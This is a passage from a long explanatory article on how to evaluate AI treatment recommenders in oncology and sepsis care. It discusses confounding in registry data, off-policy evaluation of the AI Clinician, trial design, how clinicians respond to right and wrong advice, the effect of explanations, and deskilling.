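- **The recommender made a mistake.** For one patient in Hamburg, the scan report stated that poor image quality made it impossible to judge whether surgeons could remove the tumour. The board asked for a new scan, while GPT-4 recommended surgery.
- **The board made a mistake.** In Hyderabad, the assessors preferred ChatGPT's plan for about 21 of the 35 patients where agreement was partial and the board's plan for 14. These are opinions, but they at least allow for the possibility that the board was wrong.
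- **Information was wrong or missing.** A referral form in Hamburg wrongly recorded that a patient's cancer had spread, and GPT-4 proposed palliative treatment. Another form gave a high tumour marker that had since returned to normal, after doctors drained a blocked bile duct.
- **The treatment was not available locally.** The IBM review mentions this among the reasons for disagreement with Watson. The recommendation might be good medicine at a hospital that has the drug.
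- **Both plans were acceptable.** In Brandenburg, 6 of the model's 14 major departures from the guidelines concerned patients for whom treatment after surgery was optional.

The pattern of disagreement can help to distinguish these explanations. Of the three breast cancer experts' choices of treatments that Watson had marked red, 59% came from seven of the 88 cases. In each of those seven, at least two experts had rejected Watson's advice. When several doctors reject the same plan, one doctor's carelessness or unusual preference is a less likely explanation. The plan may be bad, or the experts may share an outdated habit.

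Gehrisch and colleagues traced three of the 12 disagreements between GPT-4 and the board to problems with the referral form, three to complexities that GPT-4 had missed, and one to its ignoring the scan report. They could not explain the other five. Asking more experts about those five patients would only replace one board with a larger one. The study did not collect data on how the patients fared, which would have been a first step towards finding out whether the board's plans were good.

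## Evidence from patients' outcomes

The Hamburg patients' outcomes alone would not have shown whether the board or GPT-4 chose better, because each patient received one treatment and nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on another. Researchers call this unobserved result the counterfactual outcome.

A biopsy can often settle a disagreement about a diagnosis, but no test can settle a disagreement about treatment in the same way. If the 66-year-old woman takes only the tablets and her cancer returns, chemotherapy might not have prevented the relapse.

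Researchers can compare groups of patients, but the groups in ordinary hospital records are seldom alike, because doctors choose treatments partly based on how ill or frail the patient is. This problem, called confounding by indication, also affects recommenders trained on such records.

### How bad advice can look good

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients have a small liver tumour, and half of them also have poor liver function. Doctors can operate or block the tumour's blood supply (embolisation). A crude recommender proposes surgery for everyone. The doctors, who have not seen its advice, mostly operate on patients whose livers can tolerate surgery.

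| Liver function | Treatment received | Patients | Alive after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Surgery | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| Good | Embolisation | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Poor | Surgery | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| Poor | Embolisation | 450 | 180 (40%) |

The recommender looks good because the doctors ignored its advice for the patients it would have harmed. Of the 450 patients whose treatment matched the advice, 290 (64%) survived, compared with 240 (44%) of the other 550. If the doctors had followed the advice for everybody, and the survival rates in the table still held, only 450 patients would have survived instead of 530.

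Comparing patients with similar liver function shows the mistake, since surgery does better in the top half of the table and much worse in the bottom half. This comparison works here only because somebody recorded liver function and nothing else affected both the doctors' choice and survival.

### Asking experts to judge the plans

Instead of measuring patients' outcomes, some researchers ask experts which plan is better, ideally without telling them which one came from the machine. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), experts scored the quality of each option on a grid of possible treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the highest-scoring option counted as optimal. Unlike a concordance rate, such scores distinguish a nearly optimal plan from a dangerous one.

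The method assumes that the experts know which treatment works. They can reliably spot a drug that the patient's heart could not tolerate, but their scores on a question that divides their profession mainly reflect which side they are on. Blinding does not correct for habits they share. Sepsis treatment is therefore hard to judge this way. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* describes the effect of treatment decisions on individual sepsis patients as "largely unknowable", although the decisions clearly matter on average.

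### The Korean liver cancer registry

Among the studies described here, the largest comparison of language models' treatment choices with survival is *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, PLOS Medicine, 2026). It used a South Korean national registry of patients diagnosed between 2008 and 2020. After excluding those with missing data or too little follow-up, it included 13,614 previously untreated patients.

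In March 2025, ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 were each given every patient's recorded details, along with the American and European guidelines from the time of diagnosis, and had to name the single best treatment. Two liver specialists then decided whether each recommendation matched the treatment the patient had received, which had not been based on any model's advice.

The models matched the doctors' treatment for 31%, 33% and 27% of patients respectively, far below most of the concordance rates with tumour boards. One likely reason is that the models had to choose among specific treatments, including particular drugs, without any scans. The registry also records the treatment given rather than the one recommended, so if a patient refused an operation that both the model and her doctors recommended, her case would count as a disagreement.

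Yang and colleagues then compared the survival of matched and unmatched patients, using hazard ratios adjusted for recorded differences between them. A hazard ratio of 0.74 means that, at any given time, matched patients were dying at 74% of the rate of unmatched patients. The agreement figures in the table come from the paper's patient counts.

| Stage | Patients | Agreement with ChatGPT | Hazard ratio, ChatGPT | Hazard ratio, Gemini | Hazard ratio, Claude |
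|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (early) | 4,064 | 28% | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B (intermediate) | 5,265 | 39% | 1.01 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| C (advanced) | 4,285 | 24% | 1.65 | 1.59 | 1.48 |

These figures seem to show that doctors should follow ChatGPT's recommendations in early disease and go against them in advanced disease, but confounding by indication could produce much the same pattern.

In stage A, ChatGPT often recommended surgery for patients who received something milder. Doctors had used embolisation for 843 of them and destroyed the tumour with heat in another 839. Patients whose treatment differed from ChatGPT's recommendation were on average three years older and had worse liver function, so many would probably have died sooner on any treatment. Before adjustment, the hazard ratio for patients whose treatment matched was 0.63. Adjusting for recorded factors raised it to 0.74. Reweighting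 patients instead, to make the two groups similar on those factors, raised it to 0.85. If the recorded differences explain that much of the apparent benefit, unrecorded ones could well explain some or all of the rest.

In stage C, the bias probably made the advice look worse than it was. The cancer had spread beyond the liver in 62% of matched patients but 24% of unmatched ones, and the matched patients' livers were in poorer condition. The hazard ratio for matching ChatGPT's advice fell from 2.27 to 1.65 after adjustment. Patients also counted as matched when ChatGPT and the doctors both chose supportive care alone, and such patients usually have little time left. Some of the bias had the opposite effect, since 857 patients received only supportive care when ChatGPT had recommended a cancer drug.

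The stage B result may be weak evidence of how well ChatGPT judges individual patients. ChatGPT's recommendations matched the doctors' choices for 2,079 patients in this stage, and the number of matches on conventional embolisation across all stages was also 2,079. We would expect this if ChatGPT had recommended embolisation for nearly everyone in stage B, as a simple reading of the guidelines would suggest. In that case, the matched patients would simply be those who had embolisation.

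Yang and colleagues also repeated the analysis on patients who had survived at least a year, to address the bias that arises when people must live long enough to receive a treatment. The pattern remained. When they compared patients who had received the same treatment, those for whom the model had recommended it did not consistently live longer than the others. This suggests that the survival differences came largely from which treatments patients received, and from which patients could receive them, rather than from how well the models matched treatments to patients.

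Yang and colleagues conclude that language models may help in straightforward early cases but lack "sufficient contextual awareness" for complex ones. They also say that differences between patients, not the models' performance, drive the associations. This second claim has better support, and if it is right, the survival figures are not evidence that the models help in early cases or that they lack context in complex ones. The registry did not record the tumour's location, whether a surgeon could remove it, or what the patient wanted, and no statistical adjustment can make up for the missing information.

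### Estimating how an untried policy would have done

Because intensive care doctors adjust treatment every few hours, researchers need to evaluate a whole policy (a rule that gives a treatment for every situation) rather than compare two treatments once. They try to estimate how patients would have done under the policy, using records of patients whose doctors were not following it. This is called off-policy evaluation.

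The best-known case is the "AI Clinician", which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (*Nature Medicine*, 2018). They divided each patient's stay into four-hour periods and assigned each period to one of 750 states according to the patient's condition. Each treatment had five dose levels, giving 25 combinations. The system used reinforcement learning, a method for finding sequences of decisions that lead to the highest total reward. The reward was 100 points for survival and minus 100 for death.

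To score the resulting policy, the developers used a form of importance sampling. In its basic version, each patient gets a weight:

weight = (P₁ ÷ D₁) × (P₂ ÷ D₂) × … × (Pₙ ÷ Dₙ)

For each period, P is the probability that the new policy would choose the dose the patient received, and D is the probability that doctors would choose it. Each period contributes a factor of P ÷ D, and the patient's weight is the product of these factors. The policy's estimated value is the average of weight × outcome over all patients. Suppose doctors gave a dose to half the patients in some state and the new policy always gives it. A patient who received that dose gets a factor of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, because she also represents a similar patient who received a different one. A patient who received a different dose gets a factor of zero, so her outcome adds nothing to the estimate.

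This assumes that the 750 states capture everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and survival. It also requires doctors to have sometimes done what the policy recommends. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* points out that the calculation needs the probability that doctors would choose each treatment, which researchers have to estimate because it is unknown when the records come from human decisions.

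#### Few patients, and untypical ones

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, had found serious problems with this approach a few months earlier. Three of them also developed the AI Clinician. They used data from 19,275 sepsis patients to develop a similar policy, keeping a fifth (3,855) for testing. On average, only 25 of the test patients had received the policy's recommended doses throughout and therefore counted towards its score. These patients' stays averaged 3.7 periods (about 15 hours), compared with 13 periods for patients in general.

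Such a small number is expected. Even if doctors agreed with a policy 70% of the time in each period, they would agree in all 13 periods of a stay only about 1% of the time (0.7^13).

One common estimator gave the highest score to a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. The score was based only on patients who had received neither, and doctors had left them untreated because they were not very ill.

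Gottesman and colleagues also examined a simpler method, which plots mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, but they got similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody, so the curve alone doesn't show that a policy is good. The Korean study uses similar reasoning, since it compares patients by whether their treatment agreed with the model. Researchers could check its result by scoring a rule that recommends surgery for everyone in stage A. If that rule's hazard ratio were also around 0.74, the result would not be evidence for ChatGPT's recommendations in particular.

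#### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed the same warning sign in the AI Clinician's published results. Over 500 runs, giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment did. They argued that the scoring favours a policy that disagrees with the doctors in difficult cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score but not the policy's, because the policy recommended a different treatment.

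They also rebuilt the system using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. The best policy's score corresponded to about 30% mortality, compared with 40% among the actual patients. But the rebuilt system recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours.

The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model, a fraction of the data and a single hand-picked patient. The AI Clinician itself recommends more vasopressors and less fluid than doctors give, so its score could not have come from withholding drugs. In 513 of the 750 states, it recommends a combination that doctors had chosen more than 5% of the time. The developers also stressed that it was a proof of concept, "nowhere near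 ready" for use on patients, and agreed that off-policy evaluation is very difficult.

They are right that one patient on a rebuilt system proves little about the original. Their explanation of the no-drug score, that it counts only the healthiest patients, is less reassuring, because it means the scoring method can rank a lethal policy above the doctors' policy. Showing that the AI Clinician's policy differs from the no-drug policy does not show that the patients counted in its score were typical. The 5% figure is also a weak safeguard over a long stay. If doctors choose a combination one time in 20, they will choose two such combinations in a row only about one time in 400, unless the choices are linked. The few doctors who chose a rare combination may also have had reasons that are missing from the records.

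Seven years after this exchange, newer sepsis systems are still difficult to evaluate. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, call the evaluation challenge "severe" and propose another off-policy method. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses records from the same American database that the AI Clinician learned from and does not test its policy on live patients. One of its measures is how often the policy agrees with the clinicians, so the limits of concordance apply here too.

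### What a randomised trial could settle

A trial that randomly assigned patients to the board's plan or the recommender's would avoid confounding, even by unrecorded factors. It should concentrate on patients for whom the two plans differ, because outcomes under the same plan cannot show which source chooses better. Suppose the plans differ for 9% of patients, as in the earlier example with overlapping errors, and that 70% of these patients survive five years on the recommender's plan and 60% on the board's. If 60% of all other patients also survive five years, following the recommender for everyone raises overall survival by only 0.9 percentage points. By the standard formula, a trial that randomised all patients would need about 46,000 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A trial that randomised only the disagreements would need about 350 in each group, but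 it would have to screen about 7,800 patients to find them.

Doctors could ethically randomise only patients for whom they considered both plans acceptable, so the result would not cover the recommender's worst mistakes. A trial with five years of follow-up would also evaluate a version of the software that its makers had probably replaced long before the trial ended.

#### ADBoard

A randomised trial does not necessarily measure patients' outcomes. *Concordance of a decision algorithm and multidisciplinary team meetings for patients* (Ng, Oehring and colleagues, 2023) is the protocol for a randomised trial of ADBoard, a recommender for liver tumours at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The software, trained on past board decisions and guidelines, extracts the relevant facts from a patient's records and recommends treatment. The researchers planned to randomise 1,200 patients to a conventional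 tumour board or one with ADBoard.

In the ADBoard trial, the conventional board discusses every patient in both groups. In the ADBoard group, the software processes each case immediately afterwards, and the researchers record its recommendation only for the study. Patients in both groups therefore receive the same recommendations and treatment options, and follow-up ends when treatment starts, so the trial cannot show that ADBoard helps patients live longer.

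The ADBoard study's main endpoint is agreement with the conventional board, with a target kappa of at least 0.75. The protocol expects five types of recommendation, in 30%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 10% of cases, which implies chance agreement of 24%. A kappa of 0.75 would mean agreement in 81% of cases, so ADBoard could reach its target while disagreeing with the board about nearly one patient in five.

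When the two recommendations differ, the protocol sensibly has a separate meeting of liver tumour experts judge which is closer to guidelines and evidence. This meeting is typically held within four weeks, by which time test results missing from the original meeting may have arrived. Expert adjudication has the weaknesses already described, but here the experts can at least conclude that the board was wrong.

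None of the evidence described so far shows that patients fare better on treatments chosen by a recommender than on those chosen by a tumour board. Palzer and colleagues call for prospective studies of how language models affect patients' outcomes.

### What "outperforms doctors" has to specify

Claims that AI beats doctors often depend on which doctors took part and what they had to do. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) criticise one such comparison, which tested Microsoft's system against physicians on diagnosis rather than treatment. The 21 physicians were generalists, and the cases came from a journal series that selects unusual and difficult patients whose final diagnosis is known. Beating generalists on rare cases is weak evidence of how the system would compare with a specialist board on ordinary referrals.

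The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* reports that two systems, Mira and Google's Amie, also did better than physicians on parts of treatment. All the patients were simulated and text-only. Researchers can't discover how a simulated patient would have fared under a different treatment, because they or their assessors decided which treatment was "right".

A trial's results also depend on whether clinicians acted on the advice. If survival does not improve, the recommender may have been no better than the board, or clinicians may have overridden it whenever it was right. CONSORT-AI, a standard for reporting trials of AI, therefore covers how people interact with the system, what skills they need and which errors occurred, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*. *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical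 AI* adds that before researchers know the results, they should set their thresholds and decide what they will do if the system falls short. Watson's results at Manipal illustrate the need for this, because they depended heavily on what counted as agreement.

A usable claim about the 66-year-old woman's recommender might be that, among women over 60 with hormone-sensitive breast cancer and one to three affected nodes, 9% of those randomly assigned to the plan from version 2 of the system relapsed within five years, compared with 12% of those assigned to their board's plan. (The figures are invented.) Her oncologist could then ask whether this patient resembles the women in the trial and whether the hospital still runs version 2. The oncologist would also need to know how many more women in the version 2 group had chemotherapy, and how it affected them.

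## What clinicians do when a recommender disagrees

A recommender can improve a patient's treatment only if clinicians follow it when it is right and keep to their own plan when it is wrong. Many studies report only how often clinicians accepted a recommender's advice, without separating correct advice from incorrect advice.

In the earlier invented example with independent errors, the board alone is right for 850 of 1,000 patients. It disagrees with the recommender about 220 patients, and the recommender is right about 135 of them and the board about 85. If the board accepts the recommender's advice for 110 of the 220, its acceptance rate is 50%, whether or not the advice it accepts is right. If the recommender is right in 100 of those 110 cases, the board ends up right for 940 patients. If the recommender is right in only 40, the board ends up right for 820, fewer than it would have been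 without any advice.

A useful study reports how often clinicians switch to the recommender's advice when it is right and how often they switch when it is wrong. If the first rate is low, clinicians are rejecting good advice. If the second is high, the likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Neither rate covers false confirmation, in which the recommender agrees with a clinician's wrong plan, because the clinician has nothing to switch to.

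### Boards that saw the advice

The board at Manipal did not see Watson's advice when it reviewed its breast cancer decisions a second time, but it did in a later study. *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, a 2019 conference abstract by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, describes 1,000 patients with breast, lung or bowel cancer whom the board discussed between 2016 and 2018. After deciding on a plan, the board looked at Watson's recommendation and its supporting evidence. It then changed its decision for 136 patients (13.6%).

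Members attributed 55% of the changes to recent evidence that Watson supplied for a newer treatment, 30% to an alternative it offered that suited the patient better, and 15% to new insights from genetic and clinical data. Some of these changes may not have been deference, since members could read the evidence for themselves.

Somashekhar and colleagues call the 13.6% an "incremental advantage", which assumes that every change was an improvement. Only the board members who had just made the changes judged them, and the abstract reports no independent check.

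It is also hard to tell how readily the board deferred to Watson. The abstract reports 92% agreement. If that figure describes the decisions after the changes, and every change was towards Watson's advice, the board originally disagreed with that advice for 216 patients and changed its decision for 136 of them, or 63%. If it describes the original decisions, there were only about 80 disagreements, so at least 56 of the 136 changes replaced a plan that already counted as agreeing with Watson.

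Clinicians at breast cancer meetings also agreed with OncoDoc2, a guideline-based system, much more often when they used it. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* reports agreement of 72.9% without the system and 93.4% with it. These figures don't show whether the clinicians adopted the system's mistakes along with its good advice.

A more informative figure comes from a different breast cancer guideline system, built by Bouaud and colleagues. *Artificial intelligence as treatment support in breast cancer* reports that when boards changed a decision after using the system, the new decision was better in 75% of cases. The other changes were no improvement, and some may have done harm. The figure still leaves out cases in which a board saw a better plan but kept its own.

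ESMO's *Artificial intelligence can assist multidisciplinary tumour boards make faster and data-informed decisions* reports two studies in which professionals made fewer errors and agreed more with each other with AI support. The drop in errors is an improvement if the reference standard was sound. The increased agreement may not mean better decisions, because people who all follow the same advice will agree even when it is wrong.

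#### A board that changed almost nothing

The head and neck board described earlier, at a university hospital in Mainz, changed its recommendation for only one of 17 patients after seeing the output of two language models. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* reports that the board's members judged the advice potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings of one model and 17% of their ratings of the other. In some cases, a model mistook a biopsy for an operation that had left part of the tumour behind. Both models were small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, so larger ones might have done better.

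The low rate of change also reflects the study's rules. The hospital's ethics committee allowed the board to revise a recommendation only if a model's advice revealed something the board had overlooked or misjudged. Advice that recommended another reasonable treatment was not enough. Members thought the advice could improve the board's decision in 30% of their ratings for one model and 23% for the other, far more often than the board made a change.

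One board changed 13.6% of its decisions and the Mainz board changed 6%, but these rates don't show which board responded better to its recommender. The Mainz rate is based on only 17 patients, so the true rate could be as high as 29%.

### Experiments with right and wrong advice

Researchers can measure both switching rates if they control the advice. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) did this with antidepressants in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They showed 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, 17 short descriptions of patients with depression, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, made a third of them wrong, and presented them all as the output of a machine-learning model. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient whose high blood pressure had damaged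 his heart, although guidelines favour other drugs in such cases. Five experts had scored 24 drugs for each patient from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and clinicians received the score of the drug they chose.

The clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with right advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. Only the drop with wrong advice was statistically significant. Two thirds of the advice was right, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out, and the average with advice was 0.356. On these figures, advice would have to be right more than about 68% of the time to raise the average, but this is only a rough estimate because the gain is so uncertain.

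Most of the benefit the clinicians missed came from rejecting good advice. When the recommendation was right, always following it would have scored 1, but the clinicians averaged 0.384. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. The clinicians had some reason for caution, because Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as the work of a different model, so nobody could learn how reliable any one model was.

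Their confidence gave no warning of the errors. It averaged 3.67 out of 5 without advice and 3.62 after wrong advice.

#### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

Intensive care doctors were much better at recognising bad advice in a more realistic setting. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and a vasopressor before and after seeing a recommendation. Four recommendations were safe, and two were dangerously high or low, such as a large increase in vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was already raised. The researchers then asked whether the doctor would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

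The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Including requests for a senior colleague's opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%. Junior doctors were more likely than senior ones to ask for an opinion (70% versus 28%).

These results probably overstate how well doctors catch bad recommendations, because Festor and colleagues used extreme doses and acknowledge that milder errors might be harder to catch. A plausible but inferior cancer drug would be much harder to spot. The 29% also includes rejections that may have been reasonable, since a doctor may stop one safe dose because she prefers another. A few of the apparent mistakes may be fair disagreements with the safe and unsafe labels. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the labels.

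*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites a diagnostic study in which only 10% of the 50 general practitioners who received incorrect advice about a skin problem disagreed with it. They did far worse than the intensive care doctors, most likely because a GP has less specialist knowledge for judging advice on skin disease than an intensive care doctor has for recognising an absurd dose. A tumour board might respond like the intensive care doctors for common cancers and like the GPs for very rare ones.

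### Adapting the advice

Clinicians can also accept part of a recommendation and change the rest. Some of the intensive care clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* did this, and "negotiate" in the title refers to it. Its lead author, Venkatesh Sivaraman, and other colleagues have since measured the effect in a randomised experiment, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*.

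The study recruited 228 US critical care physicians in late 2025 and gave each four to six difficult sepsis cases. Physicians saw either one recommended treatment, a few options to consider, or a few options to avoid, and everyone also decided one case without advice. The advice came from a real model, which did badly on these cases. Optimal choices in the table are those the study's expert panel had scored highest.

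| What the physicians saw | Optimal choices they made | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | – |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than they would have by following it. They also did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. They did about nine percentage points better than physicians without advice, but that difference was not statistically significant.

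The recommendations misled some clinicians. They chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. But when the advice was poor, the share choosing a plan one step away from the recommended one on the grid of fluid and vasopressor options rose from 25.5% without advice to 38.8% with it. When the advice was good, that share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. With poor advice, these neighbouring plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

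Sivaraman and colleagues think that seeing a single recommendation prompted physicians to reassess the patient. The direct evidence is thin. Seven participants wrote that the advice made them think harder, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. A simpler explanation may account for some of the result. If the model's poor recommendations were often close to the best plan, physicians needed to adjust them only slightly to reach it.

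This limits how far the experiment applies to a tumour board. Clinicians can give slightly more or less fluid, but the 66-year-old woman either receives chemotherapy or does not. A board can adapt other parts of a plan, for example by accepting an operation but asking for another scan first.

Less prescriptive advice did not protect physicians from errors either. When the list of options to avoid wrongly included a good treatment, they trusted the list and chose a listed treatment in 4.1% of decisions instead of 15.5%.

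The sepsis model had looked better than doctors when the researchers used a form of importance sampling to score it on the records of 6,928 past patients. That advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal results in several organ systems and in those for whom the reasonable treatments varied most. If the same is true of cancer recommenders, a tumor board will get the worst advice on the patients whose treatment is hardest to decide.

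### Whether explanations help

Developers often add explanations to help clinicians tell good advice from bad. Jacobs and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation. The last column below is calculated from their scores, using their ratio of two correct recommendations to one incorrect one.

| Explanation shown with the recommendation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice | Combined |
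|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 | 0.362 |
| A statement that the advice used the patient's diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 | 0.342 |
| Four facts from the history that influenced the model | 0.397 | 0.262 | 0.352 |
| Prescribing rules that applied to the patient | 0.390 | 0.327 | 0.369 |

None of the explanations changed the combined score much. Clinicians had the lowest score in the table when they received wrong advice with four influential facts. That score was significantly below the 0.357 they scored without advice, but not clearly below their score for wrong advice with no explanation. A list of facts about the patient may make a bad recommendation seem to fit her.

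The prescribing rules did slightly better, perhaps by chance. They are at least a more promising kind of explanation, because a psychiatrist can check them. If the system recommends a sedating drug because the patient has insomnia, she can confirm the insomnia and decide whether sedation is a good idea. A list of influential facts would not show her why any of them supports the drug.

Nagendran and colleagues found that explanations had little effect. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe for sepsis patients on a computer, sometimes with doses suggested by the AI Clinician. The suggestions shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour compared with prescriptions for the same patients without them. When the doctors also saw which patient data had influenced the system most, the shift was 85 millilitres an hour. Nobody knows the correct dose for these patients,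 so the experiment measured how much the advice changed prescriptions, not whether it improved them.

AI suggestions shifted prescriptions by 90 millilitres an hour, and doses chosen by other doctors shifted them by 70. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the AI had more influence than the other doctors, because only the AI shift was statistically significant. That comparison is weak, since they did not show that the two shifts differed significantly from each other, and the AI and the other doctors suggested different doses.

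The doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice any more closely. Surveys in which clinicians praise a system's explanations are therefore weak evidence that the explanations change decisions, let alone improve them.

Eye-tracking in the simulated ward suggests that doctors recognised bad advice by comparing the recommended dose with what they already knew about the patient. The 19 doctors for whom the equipment worked glanced at unsafe recommendations 37% more often than at safe ones, but they did not look more often at the accompanying explanations, the chart or the monitor.

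The board at Manipal saw the evidence behind Watson's recommendations, a fuller explanation than any in these experiments. A trial report might help a board judge a recommendation, but nobody compared the board's responses with and without the evidence.

### When both are wrong

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), writing about diagnosis in *AI and XAI second opinion*, argue that false confirmation is especially hard to detect. Their simulations suggest that it would be common in practice, and they advise doctors to reach their own decision before consulting the system.

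The treatment experiments above do not establish how often wrong advice misleads clinicians. Jacobs and colleagues recorded only one choice per scenario, so a clinician who picked the wrong drug after wrong advice might have picked it anyway. Festor and colleagues recorded prescriptions before and after the advice, but the unsafe doses it recommended were so extreme that few doctors would have chosen them initially.

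To measure false confirmation, researchers could record a clinician's plan and the checks she intends to make, and then select the cases where the plan is wrong. They would show her agreement from the system in a random half of those cases and nothing in the other half. Suppose she had meant to ask for a second reading of the biopsy in 30% of these cases and still did so when she saw nothing, but in only 10% when the system agreed with her. The agreement would have removed two thirds of the chances to catch the error, and the switching rate would still be zero. (These figures are invented.)

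If a board decides before seeing the recommendation, as the Mainz board did, the recommender cannot cause the board's original mistake. Deciding first does not help when both have used the same faulty pathology report, and a board that has already committed itself may be especially pleased to see agreement. The Mainz researchers also note that doctors may find it harder to abandon a decision once they have made it.

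### Whether the combination beats the better of the two

A clinician and a recommender working together may do worse than the better of them would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

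The two treatment experiments that scored both the clinicians and the model fit this pattern. Jacobs and colleagues designed their system to score 0.667, far above the clinicians, yet clinicians scored no higher with it than without it. In the sepsis experiment, the model did worse than unaided physicians. Physicians who saw a single recommendation did better than both, though their lead over unaided physicians may be due to chance. Clinicians may be better at correcting a weak model than at recognising a strong one. Marwaha and colleagues suggest structured rules for how clinicians and models interact as a remedy.

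Language models have produced some more encouraging results on management decisions. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through written cases with or without GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher on the experts' marking scheme than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Unlike the clinicians in the antidepressant study, they gained most of the benefit of the advice, but they did not clearly improve on it.

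The largest result comes from ordinary practice at 15 clinics belonging to Penda Health, a primary care provider in Kenya. Cancerworld reports that across 39,849 visits, clinicians with a decision support tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Penda ran the evaluation with OpenAI, which made the underlying language model. The 13% is a net figure, so the tool could have prevented 13 treatment errors in every 100 and caused none, or prevented 20 and caused 7. Many primary care errors can also be identified from a guideline, whereas a tumour board's disputed cases are often ones that guidelines don't settle.

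Whether a hospital should compare clinicians who use a recommender with the better of the two alone, clinician or recommender, depends on its alternatives. If a clinician must make the final decision anyway, the relevant comparison is between clinicians with the recommender and clinicians without it. The gap between the combination and the recommender alone still matters, because it measures how much good advice clinicians fail to use.

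### Whether reliance erodes skill

Clinicians can correct a recommender only if they keep the skills to do so. The best-known evidence that they may lose these skills comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations that doctors carried out without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced such a system. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the months after.

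The fall of six percentage points is large, and a missed adenoma can have serious consequences. But the study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use the system, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. The doctors may also have paid less attention when the system was off, without losing any skill. Such inattention would be just as bad for patients at the time, but easier to reverse.

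The result carries over only partly to treatment decisions. Finding an adenoma is a detection task that depends on sustained visual attention, and the doctor performs it many times a week. Choosing between operations depends more on knowledge and argument, which may fade more slowly. However, a decline would be harder to detect, because a board has no equivalent of the success measure that a hospital can track every month for colonoscopy. If an oncologist's judgement about chemotherapy declined by the same amount, the effect would take years to appear in her patients' outcomes and would be hard to attribute to her.

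Trainees may be the greater concern, because a trainee who always sees the recommendation first may never learn to weigh a patient's heart disease against the benefit of a drug, as an experienced oncologist already can. There seems to be no equivalent of the colonoscopy study for treatment choice, so any estimate of how quickly experienced clinicians would lose this skill, or trainees would fail to develop it, is a guess. A hospital could look for both effects by switching the recommender off for a random sample of cases each year and having an outside panel compare the board's plans for those cases with its plans from earlier years.

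### What group discussion adds or removes

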